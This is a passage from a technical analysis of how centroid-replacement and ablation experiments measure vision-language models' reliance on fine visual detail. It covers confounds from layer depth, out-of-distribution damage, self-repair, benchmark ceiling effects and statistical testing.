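In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the harm from replacement drops between 43 and 57 percent of the way through the layers. In a 36-layer model, that range would run from about layer 15 to layer 21, so replacement at layer 16 could come before or during the drop in these models.

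This is an observation about only seven models. If losses were unrelated to depth, the three largest would fall in the three deepest models once in 35 times, and even this overstates the evidence because all three are Qwen models. The pattern doesn't hold among the other four, where the 32-layer models lose less than the 28-layer ones. Models also may not all reach the same stage at the same fraction of their depth.

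Still, relative depth is a possible confound for any claim that the Qwen3-VL models use more visual detail than the others. The simplest check would be to repeat the experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B at layer 20 or 21, with a new centroid bank. If its performance drop shrank from 9.1 points to about 2, the difference from the 7B model would mostly reflect the choice of layer. If the drop stayed near 9, the 3B model would probably depend on its visual residuals until a later layer than the 7B model does.

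### Separating the explanations

A proper test would fit a separate centroid bank for every layer, using the same photographs, the same prompt and several K-means starts, and then measure the visual cost at every layer for each task. This would show more precisely where the visual cost falls and remove the mismatched samples, but both explanations would still be possible.

To distinguish them, the experimenter could combine replacement with blocked attention. The block has to cover every position after the image, including formatting tokens, because Salazar and colleagues point out that information could otherwise travel through those. For layer 16, the main predictions are:

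| Intervention | If the text has copied the detail | If the visual vectors have become simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Replace visual tokens at layer 16 | Small cost | Small cost |
| Block text from the image after layer 16 | Small cost | Large cost |
| Block text from the image up to layer 16, then also replace visual tokens there | Large extra cost from replacement | Small extra cost from replacement |

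The third row is the most informative. Blocking attention up to layer 16 prevents the text tokens from copying visual information early, so they have to get it from the visual tokens afterwards. Suppose this block alone lowers accuracy from 69 to 60 percent. If replacement then lowers it to 45, the residuals still contained detail that the centroids couldn't supply, and early copying had been hiding its importance. If replacement lowers it only to 59, the centroids contain nearly everything the later layers can use for these questions.

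Combining replacement with a block *after* layer 16 would be pointless, because the later text tokens couldn't attend to the replaced vectors. The early block may reduce accuracy to chance, in which case replacement couldn't lower it further and the experimenter would have to block fewer layers, such as 8 to 16. The early block may also cause the model to use visual tokens in later layers in a way it normally doesn't. The result would then show what the visual tokens at layer 16 can support, and only indirectly what the intact model does with them.

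## Does accuracy fall because detail is lost or because processing is damaged?

Damage to a model's processing is a serious concern when replacement lowers its score a lot, but a minor one when the score barely falls, since damage would normally make the drop larger. Replacing the visual tokens lowers the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 21 points at layer 12, and those of the two Qwen3-VL models by about 16 points at layer 16. These drops could be due entirely to the loss of fine detail, or partly to the models working badly on vectors unlike any they normally produce.

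### How a centroid can do harm

A centroid is an average, and an average of typical vectors need not be a typical vector. One difference is its length. If $\mu$ is the average of a group of vectors $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2$$

so the centroid is shorter than a typical member of its group. If the residuals make up 36 percent of the average squared length, the centroid is only 80 percent as long. Qwen's language models rescale each vector before every attention and feed-forward step, which hides some of this difference. But each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector, and the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one.

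A centroid can also fall between two kinds of vector that the model handles well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small circuit with three units. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of the input, or zero if that sum is negative. The circuit chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The first two rows of the table show the two kinds of class A input, and the third shows the same weights applied to their average.

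| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Average: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Suppose both inputs have this average as their centroid. Replacing each input with the centroid then erases only the difference between two kinds of class A input. The circuit gets both inputs wrong, although that difference is irrelevant to the answer. The circuit doesn't rely on the difference, because swapping one kind for the other never changes its choice, but an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it does.

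Replacement also makes tokens less diverse, which can change how the model distributes its attention. Suppose one of 100 visual tokens has an attention score of 5 and the others have 0. The softmax gives that token 60 percent of the attention. If that token and 19 others are replaced by a shared centroid with a score of 0.25, each of the 20 gets about 1 percent of the attention, or 24 percent in total. Most of the attention then goes to irrelevant parts of the image, even if the centroids still contain all the information needed to answer the question.

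Two other problems come from how researchers run the test. Tokens from a painting lie further from centroids fitted on photographs, so replacement changes them more than it changes tokens from a photograph. Also, by layer 16 the text tokens already contain information from the intact image. Replacing the visual tokens there gives the later layers a mix of intact text states and altered visual states that never occurs in normal use.

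### How redundancy and compensation hide use

A small drop in accuracy can lead to the opposite error of concluding that the model doesn't use the removed detail. The model may use it but have other copies of it, such as those in the text tokens, or later layers may make up for the loss.

A model can compensate for a missing signal even without a copy of it, because later components can contribute more to make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose one component normally adds 2 to the margin for "red" and a later component adds 1, but the later one adds 2.5 when the first is removed. Removing the first component then lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5, and this drop of 0.5 is only a quarter of the component's normal contribution. As Liu and Chen point out in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), self-repair complicates any method that infers a component's role from downstream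 effects.

Paruchuri and colleagues give an example of later layers responding to an intervention. They replaced the text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layer 12 for one forensic question and measured how much attention the final position paid to the image. At layer 22, the image's share of attention rose from 3.6 to 11.1 percent. The average over the three layers they measured rose from 3.4 to 8.3 percent, although only about half of the attention heads showed an increase. The extra attention did not change the model's wrong answer. The increase may have occurred because attention weights sum to one, so the image gets a larger share if the replaced text attracts less.

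### Retraining and better replacement values

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into the same problem, which they call missingness bias, when they tested which pixels a model uses. Blacking out a region removes information, but it also adds a black rectangle, which may shift the classifier's prediction toward another class.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain, which deletes the pixels that a given method ranks as most important and trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model was trained on images with deleted pixels, a fall in its accuracy more plausibly reflects missing information. In a test on artificial data, accuracy held until 75 percent of the features were gone, when the procedure reached the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues also noted that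 if features are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until the last of them is removed.

However, *GANMEX* (2020) notes that retraining measures a series of new models rather than the original one. The same objection applies to the multimodal models that Qi and colleagues retrained on fewer visual tokens. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the procedure's scores are persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

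The alternative is to keep the original model and choose better replacement values. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the model produces. An average over many inputs is closer to normal but has the problems of a centroid. Resampling at least uses a vector that the model produced for another input. Liu and Chen also mention optimal ablation, which searches for the value that distorts the model's behaviour least.

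Combining parts of normal vectors can produce a vector outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which all normal vectors lie within a distance $r$ of a centre. If one vector is at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another is at $(0, r)$, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the range because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

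Grant and colleagues then tested three common ways of altering internal vectors in language models. All three moved the vectors further from their normal distribution than ordinary variation would. One method replaces each vector with an approximate reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes vectors as combinations of a few learned features. Of the three, this method is the most similar to centroid replacement, which they did not test.

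### Harmless and harmful departures

An unusual vector leaves the result unchanged if the direction in which it has moved doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless, and contrast it with a pernicious one, which activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs).

Their small circuit shows how this happens. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 output zero, but unit 3 outputs 0.5, which switches the circuit to class A. The experimenter hoped for this switch, but unit 3 is inactive for every normal input. Damage can therefore produce right answers as well as wrong ones, so even a small drop in accuracy could in principle be misleading.

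Correct answers that the network reaches in an unusual way still support the claim that centroids contain enough information for it to answer a question, but not the claim that the intact model normally answers from coarse content.

Measuring how far altered vectors lie from normal ones may not reveal whether an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a random one of these misleading successes as more suspect than a genuine one, where 50 percent is chance. Distance to the nearest normal vector scored 21 to 46 percent on a pronoun task and at most 62 percent on any task. The misleading interventions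 often produced vectors closer to normal than the genuine ones did.

A test on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen recorded each neuron's normal range in runs that gave the same answer, then kept the neurons within those ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 82 to 100 percent when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but much lower on most models and tasks when only the combination of values was abnormal.

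In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions seemed to depend on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is mildly reassuring, but the check for out-of-range neurons detected at most 2.6 percent of the known cases in which only the combination was abnormal. The interventions also changed one text position at a time, whereas centroid replacement changes every visual token at once.

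The downstream test could be adapted to centroid replacement. An experimenter would record the range of each neuron's activation on intact images, then keep the activations within those ranges while replacing the visual tokens. If the 21-point drop in accuracy at layer 12 shrank to 10, abnormal activity probably caused about half of the original drop. If the drop stayed at 21, lost detail would be a more likely cause, though abnormal combinations of activations could still be responsible.

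### The fourfold gap between text and vision

Damage to processing matters most when interpreting the best-known result in *The Cost of Language*, that replacing text lowers accuracy four times as much as replacing visual tokens. The two procedures use the same formula, number of centroids and photographs, but differ in almost every other way.

| | Visual replacement | Text replacement |
|---|---|---|
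| Layer | 16 | 12 |
| Content overwritten | The image | The question, instructions and answer options |
| Tokens overwritten in one forensic question | 1,314 | Fewer than 100, by a rough count |
| Vectors used to fit the bank | 707,414 | 32,000 |
| Average vectors per centroid | 2,763 | 125 |
| Variety in the fitting data | 2,000 photographs | One prompt, repeated with each photograph |

The prompt for the text bank was "Describe what you see in this image", followed by "Answer:". Each photograph contributes 16 tokens, so the 256 text centroids average only 16 centroids per prompt position. These centroids can reflect differences between photographs, but none come from questions about counting, depth or forgery.

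Text replacement overwrites the tokens after the image, so only the choice of centroids still carries information about the user's question. The visual tokens can't make up for this loss, because they are the same whatever the question is. Visual replacement at layer 16 is much less damaging, because the text tokens may already hold copies of what they need from the image. A model that depended equally on visual and text tokens would still lose more from text replacement.

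Text replacement already lowers accuracy to a floor near chance, so the size of the drop can't reflect any further damage. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the drop was exactly 27.2 points with each of eight centroid banks. On MME's yes/no questions, text replacement lowered the model's balanced accuracy from 85.7 percent to exactly 50.0 percent, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. Paruchuri and colleagues note that the model may default to "no".

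Dividing by the drop in accuracy from visual replacement adds another problem, because some of those drops are close to zero. The ratios for individual models run from 1.5 to 34.4. The highest is for InternVL2.5-8B, which gained 0.9 points from visual replacement. Paruchuri and colleagues divided its drop in the text condition by the size of that gain, which doesn't produce a meaningful ratio.

The paper acknowledges most of the mismatch. It describes full text replacement as a stress test, not as evidence that language harms vision, and says a proper comparison needs the same layer and matched damage. The layer sweep showed that matching the layer alone would close most of the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A fair test would also need a text bank built from many different questions, and the experimenter would still have to decide what counts as removing the same amount from a question and an image.

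### Checks on the centroid bank

The two checks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's centroid bank also show how stable the ratio is. One filters out extreme vectors, and the other refits the bank from five random starts, including the original. The ratios below use unrounded visual costs.

| Centroid bank | Visual cost (points) | Text cost (points) | Text cost divided by visual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 27.2 | 19 |
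| Without the shortest 5% of vectors | 0.3 | 27.2 | about 80 |
| Without the longest 1% | 1.7 | 27.2 | 16 |
| Without either group | 2.3 | 27.2 | 12 |
| Five random starts | 1.0 to 2.8 | 27.2 | 9.7 to 26.7 |

The visual accuracy drop stays small throughout, which is good evidence that its size isn't due to extreme vectors or the random start. But a change of 2 or 3 points in that drop can move the ratio of the text drop to the visual drop from about 10 to about 80, so the ratio's exact value means very little. The constant text drop isn't evidence of precision, since any bank that destroys the question would reduce accuracy to the same floor.

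Neither check addresses damage directly. Filtering the fitting data shows whether a few extreme vectors distort the averages, but the remaining centroids are still shorter than the vectors they replace. Paruchuri and colleagues ran both checks on only one model, which barely loses accuracy. They did not refit the banks for the Qwen3-VL models, where damage might explain the large losses in accuracy.

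### The equal-norm control

One control does separate the direction of a change from its size, but Paruchuri and colleagues used it for a different result. They tested text centroid contrastive decoding, which pushes answer scores away from those of a run with partly replaced text.

Suppose the normal scores are 2.0 for option A and 1.8 for option B, so the model chooses A. With altered text, the scores fall to 1.9 and 1.0. Adding these drops of 0.1 and 0.8 to the normal scores gives 2.1 for A and 2.6 for B. The method therefore chooses B, because B's score depended more on what the replacement removed.

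With the same settings for every task, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3.27 points. In a control, the researchers moved each text token the same distance in a random direction, and the gain fell to 0.40 points. On the three tasks that benefited most, the gain was 7.77 points with the original direction and 0.24 with a random one. The direction of the change evidently matters for contrastive decoding, although the comparison used a single random seed.

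In the control, altering text tokens while keeping 40 percent of each residual improved accuracy. This result doesn't show how altering visual tokens affects accuracy. To learn whether the 21-point drop from altering visual tokens at layer 12 comes from lost detail, an experimenter would have to move those tokens in random directions at that layer and measure how much accuracy falls.

Even that control would be fairly weak. A hidden state in this model has 3,584 dimensions. If the later layers responded to only 100 of them, about 17 percent of a random movement's length would lie in those 100, since $\sqrt{100/3584} \approx 0.17$. Real residuals probably lie much more in directions that the model responds to. A random movement of the same length could therefore do little harm even if most of the damage from centroids had nothing to do with useful detail.

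Paruchuri and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on the visual side, which is more relevant here, by contrasting the normal run with one in which they had replaced the visual tokens. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3.5 for LLaVA-OV-7B and 0.8 for InternVL2.5-8B. These gains are overstated because the researchers chose the best replacement strength for each task using the same test questions. On the text side, choosing the strength this way raised the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 3.3 to 5.4 points.

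The visual residuals in Qwen2.5-VL-7B probably affect its answer scores, often in the right direction, even though removing them entirely lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points. If they had no effect, the two runs would give the same scores and contrasting them would change nothing. However, the visual side had no random-direction control, so some of the gain from contrasting the runs could come from disturbing the model in general.

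### The Token Replacement Test

A better way to detect damage is to compare replacements that remove the same content but differ in how unnatural they are. Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) did this in *Ablate-to-Validate* with the Token Replacement Test. They studied thought tokens, which some multimodal models generate before answering, like non-verbal working notes. They left the visual tokens, which represent the image, intact.

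The test keeps the image, the prompt and the number of thought tokens fixed, and changes only what the thought tokens contain.

| Replacement | What the model receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own tokens, put back unchanged | Errors in the replacement code |
| Zero | Zeros, or a constant token | The effect of removing all content |
| Random | Arbitrary noise or random tokens | The effect of removing content, mixed with possible damage |
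| Distribution-matched | Noise with a realistic average and spread | The effect of losing content, with less damage |
| First-repeat | The first token, copied to every position | The effect of losing diversity |
| Oracle | Tokens computed from the correct information | Whether the model can use good content |

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to three existing systems, called CoVT, Mull-Tokens and Mirage. They also trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to generate tokens that describe depth, either as continuous vectors or as discrete entries from a codebook. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

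| Model and task | Identity | Zero | Random | Matched | First-repeat | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVT, counting and spatial relations | 76.3 | 59.0 | 21.4 | 74.7 | 76.3 | |
| CoVT, depth and distance | 80.8 | 69.0 | 19.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | |
| Mull-Tokens, BLINK | 63.7 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 63.7 | |
| Mirage, spatial planning | 76.3 | 51.5 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-13B, continuous depth | 74.5 | | 72.6 | | 74.5 | 74.7 |
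| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, continuous depth | 68.6 | | 67.2 | | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| LLaVA-13B, discrete depth | 77.7 | 73.7 | 68.8 | | | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, discrete depth | 71.2 | 58.9 | 51.3 | | | 80.6 |

CoVT is the clearest case of damaged processing. Arbitrary noise lowers its accuracy by 55 points on the first task and 62 on the second, but noise with realistic statistics lowers it by less than 2 points on each, even though it contains no more information about the image. Nearly all of the drop under arbitrary noise must therefore come from feeding the model vectors with unrealistic statistics, so the drop is not strong evidence that CoVT depends on its thought tokens.

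Accuracy far below chance is another sign of damage. The questions about depth and distance have two options, so a model that has only lost information should still get about half of them right by guessing. CoVT gets 19 percent with arbitrary noise, so it has probably stopped giving usable answers.

The same reasoning applies to a result for Mirage. Zhang and colleagues asked the model which of three, four or five marked points was closest to the camera. Zeroing its thought tokens lowered its accuracy from 26.1 to 8.1 percent, which they took as a sign that it is especially sensitive to these tokens on this task. But guessing would also score 26.1 percent on average, so the intact tokens weren't helping it answer. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and an increase in those is a more likely explanation for the drop than a loss of depth information.

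Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses the content of discrete depth tokens. Giving it the correct tokens raises its accuracy from 71.2 to 80.6 percent, and random ones lower it to 51.3. Damaged processing can't easily explain the gain from correct tokens. The random tokens are also ordinary codebook entries, so each one is familiar to the model even if the sequence isn't. By contrast, copying the first token to every position hardly affects models with continuous tokens. In CoVT and Mull-Tokens, accuracy stays identical to two decimal places, perhaps because their thought tokens are already nearly the same as one another.

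The comparison between arbitrary and realistic noise also applies to visual tokens, but these results don't show that models ignore those tokens. A model can do without its notes about an image while it still has the image, and losing diversity among a few notes is very different from losing it among hundreds of image patches.

For centroid replacement, an experimenter could use

$$x' = \mu + \varepsilon$$

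where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same average and spread as the real residuals in that cluster. This brings the vectors back to a normal length and makes them distinct again, without restoring any detail from the image. If the cost at layer 12 fell from 21 points to 8, at least 13 points must have come from damage, because the noise can't have supplied the missing information. If it stayed near 21, the result would be harder to read, since the noise might itself act as false detail. None of the studies described here has run this control on visual tokens.

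## Do the questions and the scoring require fine detail?

An intervention can remove fine detail without damaging the model and still leave accuracy almost unchanged, if the questions can be answered without that detail. A model that recognises a photograph as a bathroom can guess that it contains a sink, so it can correctly answer "yes" when asked if there is one, even if researchers have erased the sink's tokens.

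To see how much room a benchmark leaves for detail, it helps to split a model's accuracy $A$ into three parts:

$$A = A_{\text{no image}} + (A_{\text{coarse}} - A_{\text{no image}}) + (A - A_{\text{coarse}})$$

The first part of $A$ comes from guessing and from regularities in the questions, the second is what a coarse version of the image adds, and the third is the drop in score from removing fine detail. If the first two make up nearly all of $A$, the drop will be small however the model works.

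### Removing objects from POPE images

Lan and colleagues studied this mainly on 300 questions from POPE, which ask whether an object is present in an image. They first deleted random visual tokens just before the language model. Deleting 75 percent lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, or nine questions, for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with 25 percent of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

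Because the vision encoder has already mixed information across the image by then, the researchers also altered the pixels. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when they blacked out part of each image:

| Image | All questions (%) | Object present (%) | Object absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97 | 95 | 99 |
| Top half black | 86 | 74 | 99 |
| Three quarters black | 77 | 58 | 96 |
| All black | 50 | 0 | 100 |

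Hiding evidence pushes the model towards "no", which is the right answer to the half of POPE's questions that ask about absent objects. Nearly all the errors are therefore on questions about objects that are present. Overall accuracy shows only about half of this loss, so a 3-point drop could mean that the model misses another 6 percent of the objects that are present.

Lan and colleagues then removed the queried object itself. They used one model to locate it and another to trace its outline, then blacked out either its exact pixels or the whole rectangle around it. In a third version, they used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one and checked the results by hand, which left 117 usable images. The table shows how often six models still answered "yes".

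| Model | Intact (%) | Object's pixels black (%) | Rectangle black (%) | Object swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

The first two alterations are weaker tests than they seem, because blacking out a chair's exact pixels leaves a chair-shaped hole, and a black rectangle beside a table could well hide a chair. After the swap, the right answer is clearly "no", but the models still said "yes" 27 to 63 percent of the time, probably because they were answering from the rest of the scene.

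Lan and colleagues conclude that the models' reliance on vision is shallow. But the swap also lowered the share of "yes" answers by 34 to 66 points, so the object itself determined many of the answers. The results are better evidence about POPE than about the models. If a model can often answer correctly without the object, its POPE score is very weak evidence of whether it uses the object's finer details.

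The researchers also offer a possible explanation in the vision encoder. In its later layers, vectors from different regions of the image become more alike and spread over fewer directions, which could make an object harder to distinguish from its surroundings. They did not test whether this causes the wrong answers.

### Answer margins

Accuracy also does not reflect changes in the margin, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which Lan and colleagues tracked for yes/no questions. If the two probabilities sum to 1, a margin of 4.6 means a 99 percent probability of "yes", and a margin of 2.2 means 90 percent. A fall from 4.6 to 2.2 makes "no" about ten times as likely, but the answer is still "yes".

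These were roughly the average margins that Lan and colleagues found before and after they blacked out the object's pixels:

| Image | Mean margin | Mean probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.56 | 0.93 |
| Object's pixels black | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| Rectangle black | 1.14 | 0.61 |
| Object swapped | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| All black | −0.14 | 0.47 |

Blacking out the object's pixels had half the effect of blacking out the whole image. It lowered the margin in 86 percent of cases but changed the answer far less often.

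This is one form of ceiling effect. On easy questions the model has more evidence than it needs, so it can lose much of that evidence before its accuracy falls. BLINK's spatial questions may have the same problem, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 88.8 percent on them.

For a question with four options, an experimenter could also measure the margin, which is the log probability of the correct letter minus that of the most likely wrong letter. If centroid replacement barely changed either accuracy or this margin, the case that coarse content is enough would be much stronger. A large fall in the margin would be harder to interpret, since damage to the model's processing could also cause it.

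### Accuracy without an image

*MIRAGE* (2026), by Asadi and colleagues, compares models' scores with and without images. For every pair of model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was greater than the gain in accuracy from adding them.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. On two-option questions, guessing gives 50 percent, so images can't add more than 50 points to it, even if every question requires the image. The result is stronger evidence on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. A model that scores 70 percent with images on those questions must have scored above 35 percent without them.

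In a second, stronger result from *MIRAGE*, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers without their images, beat all the frontier multimodal models and human radiologists on a held-out chest radiology benchmark. A model trained to exploit the wording of those questions can evidently infer many of the answers from it. Multimodal models may or may not use the same clues. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that answer confidently, and often correctly, without receiving an image.

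The image-free score depends on what the model receives instead of the image. Lan and colleagues used a black picture because some models don't accept a question without an image. But a black picture contains no sink, so "no" is a reasonable answer to a POPE question about whether there is a sink in it. A score of 50 percent from constant "no" answers therefore doesn't show that the questions are free of language clues.

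Another of their experiments suggests that models treat black pictures this way. When the researchers added "unknown" as an option, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78 percent of very noisy images and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81 percent, but neither chose it for black ones. On A-OKVQA, which has four-option questions about everyday scenes, seven models scored 38 to 51 percent with a black picture, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

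Researchers can also tell the model to guess, but *MIRAGE* questions this baseline too, because a model told to guess may answer differently from one that responds as if the image were there.

The visual losses on BLINK would be easier to interpret alongside the models' scores without the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B normally scores 69 percent, and its visual loss is 1.4 points. If it scored 42 percent without the images, they would be adding 27 points, and the loss would be 5 percent of that. If it scored 60 percent without them, they would be adding only 9 points, and the loss would be 16 percent of that.

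Paruchuri and colleagues report a related check with a different model. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 questions, 37 from BLINK and 42 from MMBench, on which contrastive decoding had corrected Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemini answered 93.7 percent correctly with the image and 48.1 percent without it. The image clearly matters for many of these questions, although they aren't a random sample and the two conditions used different reasoning settings. The check doesn't show how much of the image's detail matters.

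### Shrinking the image

Reducing the resolution gives a rough estimate of what a coarse image is worth. If an experimenter divides each side of the image by $D$, the model receives about $1/D^2$ as many visual tokens. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* gives these scores for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Benchmark | Full size (%) | Half the width and height (%) | One tenth of the width and height (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
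| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 51.6 |
| GQA | 62.3 | 59.2 | 43.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 80.7 | 64.9 | 13.2 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 81.6 | 65.0 | 12.1 |

Shrinking images to one tenth of their width and height reduces a 448-pixel-square photograph to about 45 pixels square. At this reduction, the model still keeps 59 percent of its margin above chance on POPE, but almost none of its ability to read charts. A small drop in score from lost visual detail would therefore be unsurprising on POPE for almost any model, but quite informative on ChartQA.

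Questions that don't require fine detail also affect research on token compression. Four compression methods that removed three quarters of the image tokens kept 83 to 85 percent of the model's original performance, averaged over eight benchmarks, while simply halving the image's width and height kept 91 percent. Compression can do better than shrinking the image when the questions need detail. With one ninth of the tokens left, the compression method VisionZip scored 48.4 percent on ChartQA, compared with 24.8 percent for the shrunken image.

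*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) finds a similar contrast with random deletion. With two thirds of the tokens removed, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score fell from 64.1 to between 57.4 and 57.8 under two random methods and three designed ones. Random deletion lowered its POPE score by about 3 percent and its OCRBench score by about 33 percent, so the average depends heavily on how many of the benchmarks involve reading.

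*Are We Using the Right Benchmark* separates easy questions, which the model gets right from a shrunken image, from difficult ones, which it gets wrong. With three quarters of the tokens removed, the compression methods scored 85 to 87 percent on the easy questions and 50 to 54 percent on the difficult ones.

The same division could help with centroid replacement, since questions that need detail should account for most of the accuracy lost when visual representations are replaced. But some questions will be in the difficult group because the model was close to changing its answer, and almost any alteration to the image would have changed it. A useful control would be to divide the questions again using a change that preserves detail, such as shifting the image by a few pixels. The experimenter should also include only questions that the model gets right from the intact image.

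### Scoring by option letter

The readout can change the measured drop in accuracy even if the model loses the same information. Paruchuri and colleagues use their four-letter readout even for questions with only two or three options, and they count the answer as wrong if the model chooses a letter that isn't listed.

Four of the six main BLINK tasks have two options. A model with no useful information would score 50 percent on them if it guessed between A and B, but 25 percent if it chose all four letters equally often. The readout could therefore add up to 25 points to the accuracy loss on these tasks. This can't explain why some losses are small, but it might inflate the 16-point losses of the Qwen3-VL models. Scoring only the listed letters would remove the problem.

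The exact form of the letter matters too, because "A" with a space before it is a separate vocabulary entry from "A" without one. The main experiment used letters without a space, and the side experiments on several other benchmarks used letters with one. In the side experiments, text replacement still lowered accuracy more than visual replacement in all 60 combinations of model and benchmark where scores weren't near chance. Which replacement lowers accuracy more therefore doesn't depend on the space, but the sizes of the drops in accuracy might.

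### Tasks with no room to fall

The ten models in the side experiments scored near chance on MMVP, a benchmark that should test fine detail well because it is built from pairs of images that a common vision encoder confuses. Visual replacement changed their accuracy by between −1 and +3 points, and text replacement by between −3 and +2. Since even destroying the question had no clear effect, the small effect of visual replacement on MMVP can't be used to tell whether the models use detail.

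This check is easy to apply elsewhere. If an intervention that should make the task impossible barely lowers the score, the experimenter shouldn't interpret a small drop caused by a visual change on the same questions.

Paruchuri and colleagues chose their six BLINK tasks partly to avoid this problem. They left out matching the same physical point across two images, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores only 32.6 percent, and matching parts by function, where it scores 17.7 percent. Chance is 25 percent on both. This choice is sensible, but it removes some of the questions most likely to need fine detail. Stronger models could still be tested on these tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 77.3 percent on matching physical points, so its visual cost there would be worth measuring.

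### Yes/no questions without option letters

The 1,000 MME questions have yes-or-no answers instead of option letters, so they help test whether the results depended on the letters. Half the answers are "yes" and half are "no", and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's balanced accuracy was 85.7 percent normally, 85.8 percent after visual replacement and 50.0 percent after text replacement. The difference between the effects of text and visual replacement therefore can't come only from the use of four option letters or from the model's existing constant preference for "yes".

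The unchanged visual score is weaker evidence about detail because many MME questions don't seem to need much of it. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 76 percent on MME with three quarters of each image black, down from 88. The small loss from visual replacement also isn't typical of all models. Across the ten that Paruchuri and colleagues tested on MME, changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 31.

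### Uncertainty on a single task

BLINK's tasks are small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 63 of 132 forensic questions correctly, or 47.7 percent. Paruchuri and colleagues calculate the uncertainty with the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ questions is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, the interval runs from 39.4 to 56.2 percent, or about 8 points either way. The swap experiment on POPE, with 117 images, has similar uncertainty. Its results of 27, 34 and 35 percent for the three Qwen3-VL models are too close to rank them, but LLaVA's 63 percent is clearly higher.

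These intervals describe one score at a time. To judge a change in accuracy, it is better to compare the model's two answers to each question, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions the test includes, and both runs use the same questions.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the questions where the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the contrastive decoding experiment, at one fixed setting, 75 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers became right and 50 right answers became wrong. The other 646 stayed as they were. If the method made no difference overall, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. The test statistic is

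$$\chi^2 = \frac{(75-50)^2}{75+50} = \frac{625}{125} = 5$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.025. A gap this large would thus occur about 2.5 percent of the time if the method had no overall effect. Treating the runs as two separate samples of 771 questions would give about 0.16, so pairing makes a considerable difference here.

The net gain is 25 answers, or 3.2 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.1. The test is evidence of some improvement but doesn't measure its size precisely.

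It also doesn't show which tasks improved. Testing six tasks separately gives six chances of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083. No task meets that threshold, since the smallest p-value was 0.014, for visual similarity.

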